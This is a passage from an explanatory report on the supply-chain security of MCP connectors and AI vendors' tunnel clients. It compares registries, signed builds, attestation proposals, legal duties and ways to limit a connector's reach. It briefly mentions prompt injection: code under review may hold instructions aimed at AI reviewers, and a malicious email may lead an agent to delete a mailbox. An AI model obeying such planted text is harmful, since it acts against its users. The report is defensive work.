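Anthropic pins both images by digest and starts cloudflared with automatic updates turned off. A running installation would therefore not change if Anthropic or Cloudflare published a harmful image or an urgent fix. Anthropic tells customers to track new proxy releases, but does not say where it announces them, either in that advice or in the set-up guides. A customer could compare the digest in the guide with their own every week. A difference would show that Anthropic had moved to another image, but not what had changed or how urgent the update was.

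### What each choice protects against

The table compares what happens to a customer who follows each vendor's instructions as written, using the ready-made download in one case and Docker Compose in the other.

| Event | OpenAI's client | Anthropic's stack |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's account publishes a harmful release for a few hours | Anyone who installs the latest release in that time gets it | No effect on customers whose configuration names an earlier digest |
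| Someone replaces a published file but keeps its version number | The customer installs it, because no step checks the digest | Docker refuses the image |
| Someone adds harmful code to the vendor's source | Outside readers may find it | For the proxy, outsiders would have to find it in the compiled program |
| An intruder changes the program during the build | A rebuild could expose it, if the builds are reproducible | Outsiders can't rebuild the proxy |
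| The vendor fixes a serious flaw | New installations get the fix, but running copies don't | Nobody gets the fix until they change the digest |

Anthropic's instructions are safer for a customer who copies them and does nothing more. A short-lived malicious release, like those of LiteLLM, axios and similar packages, would reach new installations that follow OpenAI's instructions, but not those that follow Anthropic's. A harmful change that stayed in the product for months, as the SolarWinds backdoor did, would be easier to find in OpenAI's client if somebody outside the company reads the code and rebuilds the program.

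A customer can correct the weakness in OpenAI's instructions without OpenAI's help. They can choose a release, check its provenance, record its digest, and put that release's address in the runbook in place of the latest release's. They then have a fixed artifact and readable source, but must watch for new releases and review them. Setup would take a reviewer perhaps an hour, plus time to read the code.

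Anthropic's customers can't read the proxy's source code, so they have to limit what it could do if it were altered. The Helm chart has an optional network policy that restricts the stack to Cloudflare's network and the MCP servers that the customer lists. The policy is worth switching on, but it can't set different limits for cloudflared and the proxy, because they share one network connection. Customers can also narrow the range of addresses that the proxy may call, but the proxy itself enforces that setting, so an altered proxy could ignore it. The network policy and the MCP servers' own login rules don't depend on the proxy's code. Those limits may be enough for a ticketing system or a documentation server, but before connecting a database of customer records, a company has good reason to ask Anthropic for the proxy's source code or for a report from an outside reviewer who has read it.

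## What vendors and registries would have to provide

One competent person can check a release of OpenAI's tunnel client in about an hour, plus the time to read its code. A company whose staff want thirty connectors can't repeat that work for every connector and every update. Vendors or registries would have to do part of it once for all customers and provide evidence that customers' software can check.

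Most published defences for MCP don't help with this. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the part of the system that has to enforce them. Most concern individual tools, and the paper reports persistent gaps in the supply chain, in network transport and in the applications that host the model.

### The official MCP Registry

The MCP project opened its own registry in September 2025. In late November 2026 it was still a preview, with a warning that its data might be reset, and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* sets no date for a stable version. Each entry gives a server's name, a description and where to get it, such as an npm package or a remote server's address, but the registry doesn't host the programs themselves.

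The registry verifies that the publisher controls the name. According to Model Context Protocol, only someone who can log in to the GitHub account "alice" may publish under io.github.alice, and only someone who can change the settings or website of example.com may publish under com.example. To publish under a GitHub organisation's name, a person must be one of its owners; ordinary membership used to be enough. The usual interactive login can't currently confirm that someone is an owner, so organisations publish through GitHub Actions or with a personal access token, which could be stolen.

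The registry also checks that the package links back to the entry. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* gives a different test for each kind of package.

| Kind of package | What the registry looks for |
|---|---|
| npm | The entry's name in the package's settings file |
| PyPI, NuGet (for .NET) and crates.io | The entry's name in the README |
| Container image | The entry's name in a label inside the image |
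| MCPB, a format that packs a server into one file | The letters "mcp" in the download address |

The publisher must also supply a SHA-256 digest for MCPB files. The registry doesn't check the file against the digest, but the customer's application does before installing, so nobody can swap the file undetected after the entry appears.

All of this takes a publisher a few minutes and a customer no time. It would have helped with postmark-mcp, because only Postmark could have listed a server under its own domain, and a customer who knew to look for com.postmarkapp would have rejected anything else. But the impostor could have listed the same package under his own GitHub name and passed every test, so the customer still has to know which name to expect.

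The checks themselves have had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw, now fixed, that let the registry accept a container without confirming who owned it. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists another that could have let an attacker publish under someone else's GitHub name.

The registry does not examine code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* assigns security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Nine of those marketplaces accepted OX Security's malicious test server without review. The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they keep servers with known vulnerabilities, and in their moderation policy they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". An entry's details can't change after publication, but a container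 entry may identify its image by a movable label instead of a digest, so the same entry can later lead to a different image.

### Docker's MCP Catalog

The container company Docker runs a smaller and stricter catalogue. It had more than 300 servers in early December 2026, when it was still in beta, compared with the 21,643 that Kraishan counted in the official registry. Some of Docker's servers are remote services that their providers run. Docker says it builds and signs the rest itself.

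A developer submits a server by proposing an entry in Docker's public repository. Docker's automated checks reject any entry that doesn't name one exact commit of the server's source code. Docker builds the image from that commit, records the commit in the image's metadata and signs the result. Docker (2025) gives a command that checks the signature and prints the commit. Its example checks the image labelled "latest", so a customer should substitute the digest of the image they intend to run.

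This lets customers see which source an image came from and who built it, which they otherwise struggle to find out. It also removes a common point of attack. The line that copied emails in postmark-mcp existed only in the npm package, and the malicious LiteLLM releases of March existed only on PyPI, so builds from the projects' repositories would have contained neither.

If Docker builds a server on a day when one of the server's dependencies is compromised, and the project hasn't pinned that dependency, the malware goes into the image and Docker signs it. Once somebody reports the compromise, the customer can search the SBOM to see whether the image includes the affected package.

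The other danger is a malicious commit. Every night an automated job looks for new commits in each server's repository and proposes an update. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex review the changes, and Docker runs both in containers without internet access or secrets because text in the code might contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. A critical finding blocks the update, while a high- or medium-severity finding produces a warning and leaves the decision to a person. Docker said in December 2025 that its staff read all the reports but hoped to eventually approve most updates automatically. By then the AI reviewers had found security bugs but no deliberate malware, so nobody outside Docker knows how they would do against a careful attacker.

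Docker pays for the building and reviewing. In exchange, the customer accepts Docker's build in place of the vendor's and trusts Docker's signing key. A company can also limit what its AI agents can find by defining its own catalogue from Docker's entries and its own private servers.

### Admission checks

Evidence in a registry protects a customer only if the program that starts the connector checks it. Stacklok's ToolHive, which runs MCP servers in containers, already does this for some servers. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* shows the record stored for GitHub's MCP server, which lists the expected repository, release workflow and signing authority. ToolHive refuses a container whose provenance differs. Stacklok supplies these values, whereas customers have to look them up themselves for OpenAI's client. The check would not stop an attacker who hijacks the genuine workflow, as happened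 at TanStack.

Some applications can also restrict employees to an approved list of servers. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) announced that the VS Code editor could block any server missing from a company's registry. The larger Visual Studio editor displayed the list at that time but let every server run.

A proposal from May 2026 would build a check into MCP itself. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes how the company Enclawed wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving the model every tool that Google might add. The design works as follows:

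1. The server's operator publishes a short signed document at a fixed address on the server's own host. It names the operator, the server and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted".
2. The customer's application fetches the document and looks for the signing key in a list of keys that the customer has approved.
3. It checks that the key hasn't expired, that the customer trusts this key to vouch for that class of data, and that the signature is valid.
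4. It checks that the class is high enough for the data in question. If the document lists permitted hosts, the server's host must be among them.
5. It then allows only the tools on the customer's own list for that server, and adds every decision to a log designed to reveal tampering.

"Attested" here means that someone the customer trusts has vouched for the server. The document contains no digest of the server's code, so an operator can replace the program and keep the same document.

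Metere had a language model write tool names and forged documents to try to get past the software, which rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 distinct forgeries. This is weak evidence of security in practice, because the software compares tool names exactly and the model had no approved signing key. It mainly shows that the program follows its design. A smaller set of hand-written tests was more useful because it uncovered a weakness in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong host.

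For an ordinary customer, the strongest part of the proposal is probably the list of approved tools, which needs no cooperation from the operator. A model that has read a malicious email can't delete a mailbox if the application doesn't pass on the request. The list doesn't help when an approved tool misbehaves, as Metere acknowledges, and any customer would have approved postmark-mcp's email tool.

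The signed document is further from use. Public servers don't publish one, so Enclawed's connection to Google instead relies on a description of Google's server that Enclawed signs itself. Each customer would also have to maintain the approved keys, data classes and tool lists.

The matching change to the standard is SEP-2809 (a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the formal route for changing MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* listed it as a draft in July 2026. The same list included an open item, with no one leading it, on whether to address supply-chain integrity in the protocol, in registries or in a separate standard. In November, Model Context Protocol still included server attestation and provenance in the security group's scope, but the standard required neither.

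The draft also needs revision. It gives operators a second option, which is to deliver the document in the server's reply to MCP's opening handshake, but the July 2026 version of MCP removed that handshake.

### Signed records of each call

The company that keeps Metere's log can trust it, but an auditor or business partner would have to take that company's word that the log hasn't been falsified. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) presents a way to avoid this called Confidential MCP, with an open source implementation named cMCP.

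The customer runs cMCP as a gateway between the agent and its tools, inside a protected area of the processor like the ones attested builds use. When the gateway starts, the hardware's signed report includes a fingerprint of the company's written policy. The gateway then checks every tool call against the policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds each decision to a sealed, signed record, so an outsider can confirm offline which policy was in force and how the gateway applied it to each call. By default the gateway signs one record per session, but customers can set it to sign one per call.

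cMCP is free, but the customer needs a machine with suitable AMD or Intel processors, usually rented from a cloud provider. It also runs on ordinary hardware, but then no chip maker's signature backs the record. In July 2026 it was a developer preview. Its developers had tested the verifier on genuine reports from a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and a Google Cloud machine with an Intel one.

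Physical attacks on the hardware, such as TEE.fail, also apply to Confidential MCP, as Siddique points out. For a customer choosing a connector, the more important limitation is that the record stops at the gateway. It shows that an agent asked to send an email and that the policy allowed it, but not what the email server did next. Confidential MCP would therefore have recorded every one of postmark-mcp's emails as approved. Extending the evidence to the tool server is still future work. For now, Confidential MCP is most useful after an incident, when a company has to prove which calls its agents made.

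### The vendor's end of the connection

Publishing a tunnel client's source lets a customer see what leaves the network and where it goes, but reveals nothing about the vendor's servers. OpenAI's tunnel service and Anthropic's back end both handle requests and replies in readable form. The client's code can't show how long those servers keep the data, which employees can read it, or whether one customer's requests are safely separated from another's. The client also can't distinguish a request from an employee from one sent by an intruder inside the vendor's systems, since both arrive over the same connection.

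Customers usually rely on contracts and auditors' reports for assurance about the software a vendor runs. An auditor can examine a vendor's controls over several months, but customers can't tell from the report which program will handle a future request.

Protected hardware could provide evidence of which code a server is running. Glama's directory entry for *attestable-mcp-server* describes an open source MCP server that does this on a small scale. When a client connects, the server presents a certificate that identifies its running code, which anyone can compare with a build of the public source.

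The evidence has to be tied to the connection that carries the data. Otherwise a dishonest operator could pass along a report from a genuine machine while a different machine reads the requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has formed a working group on this problem, according to FOSDEM's *Standardization and Open-source Implementation of Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*. Reddy and Mihalcea published a first draft of the general design, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) Architecture*, in July 2026.

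### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has already built something like this for a mass market with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

1. Apple adds a fingerprint of every production software release to a public transparency log.
2. When a server starts, its security chip signs a report of the software it is running and the server's public key.
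3. The user's device checks the report against the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers with a logged release can read it.
4. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry.

In October 2024 Apple published tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac examine these releases. Researchers can check that the log is consistent, download a release and compare it with its log entry. They can also run it in a virtual machine, send test requests to a small model and modify the software to see how it reacts. Apple published the source code of a few components, including the one that creates and checks the servers' reports, and offered up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

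Outside researchers still can't check everything. Most of the published software is compiled, so reading it takes the same slow work as unpacking Anthropic's proxy, and nobody can rebuild the whole release from source. The virtual machine is not one of Apple's servers, so users depend on Apple's own inspections of the hardware, and a third party observes only part of those. A harmful release could also run for weeks before researchers received it, although the log entry would remain as proof that Apple had used it.

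If a tunnel used this approach, the client would check the vendor's servers before passing on a reply. Customers could read the code for this check in OpenAI's client. But the tunnel service is only the first of the vendor's systems to see the data, and the servers that run the model would need the same treatment, which is expensive. Apple designs the phone, the server, its chip and the operating system, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on several kinds of chip in other companies' data centres.

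### Duties in law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will make some of this evidence compulsory. It covers software that a company supplies in the course of business in the EU, even if the software is free.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
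| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply |

The reporting duty already covers products on sale before that date. A manufacturer has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and it must also tell affected users. From December 2027 it must design its products securely, fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years, and check the outside components it includes. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

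OpenAI's tunnel client is free, but it probably counts as a commercial product because it exists to connect customers to a paid service. The Act also treats a manufacturer's remote processing as part of the product if the product can't work without it. The tunnel service fits that description, so the Act is one of the few measures here that covers the vendor's end of the connection.

The Act treats open source more lightly. An unpaid developer who publishes a connector as a hobby has no duties under it. Organisations that support open source projects without selling them, such as foundations, must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they don't face fines. A company that builds such a project into its own product is responsible for the result. A customer who installs a hobbyist's connector directly from npm therefore gains nothing from the Act.

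Even for commercial products, the Act requires less than a careful reviewer would want. A manufacturer must draw up an SBOM, but it need cover only direct dependencies and doesn't have to be given to customers. For many MCP servers, such a list would have omitted LiteLLM, which was installed as a dependency of another package. The Act doesn't require reproducible builds or public build provenance. It does favour automatic security updates by default, though its preamble makes an exception for products in professional networks, where administrators usually want to choose when to update.

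US federal policy has moved the other way. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to use only software whose makers had signed a statement that they followed certain secure development practices, such as keeping build systems separate from other networks. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's plan to have suppliers submit evidence for those statements. In January 2026 the Office's memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the general requirement. Each agency now sets its own policy according to risk, and may still ask for the signed statement or an SBOM.

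The statement did little to help someone judge a connector, because it described a company's practices rather than any particular file. SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith while its build system was compromised. But the government is a large customer, and its demand gave vendors a reason to keep records that other buyers could also request.

### Limiting what a connector can reach

While these measures are incomplete, customers can reduce the harm a bad connector could do. This doesn't require the vendor's help, and it works equally well against attacks that every earlier check would miss.

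The connector's login matters most. Each connector should have its own login, limited to the records it needs and read-only unless it has to make changes. If the private system accepts users' own tokens, these are better than a shared login because the system then applies its existing rules for each person. MCP's own permissions aren't precise enough for this. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* says they control whether an application may use a server, but not whether an agent should make a particular call with particular arguments. The database or ticketing system therefore has to enforce the limits itself.

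Credentials should also expire quickly. After LiteLLM's second compromise, on 21 October 2026, the attackers were still trying out stolen Amazon keys hours after the malicious release appeared, by which time many keys with a one-hour life would have expired. Some gateways make this easier, such as one from Docker that takes credentials from a company's secret store when a tool runs, so they don't sit in configuration files on laptops.

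The second limit is on outbound traffic. Docker's *MCP Security* lists unrestricted internet access among the common weaknesses of MCP deployments. A tunnel client needs to reach only its vendor's service, the MCP server and perhaps a login server, so a firewall can block everything else. That would have stopped LiteLLM's malware from sending stolen passwords to the attackers, and the fake exchange servers from fetching their main payload. Blocking traffic is harder on a laptop, where the browser needs the whole internet, but the connector can run in a container with its own network rules or on a separate machine.

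A firewall that allowed postmark-mcp's legitimate messages would also have allowed its hidden copies, because both went through the same email service. A customer could have caught the copies with a gateway that inspects what a server sends, or by checking the email service's records.

Logs are the last safeguard. They should come from systems the connector doesn't control, because a tampered program can leave its own actions out of its log. A database can record each query made under the connector's login, and a firewall can record each connection it refuses. An administrator can then ask why a ticketing connector read ten thousand records overnight, or why it tried to contact an unfamiliar address. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that can also hold sensitive calls until somebody approves them, and block or log suspicious replies.

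Checking the logs mainly takes a person's time, and it can take little. An email service normally lists every recipient of a message, so an administrator who opened the record of a single message sent through postmark-mcp would probably have seen the extra address on the first day.
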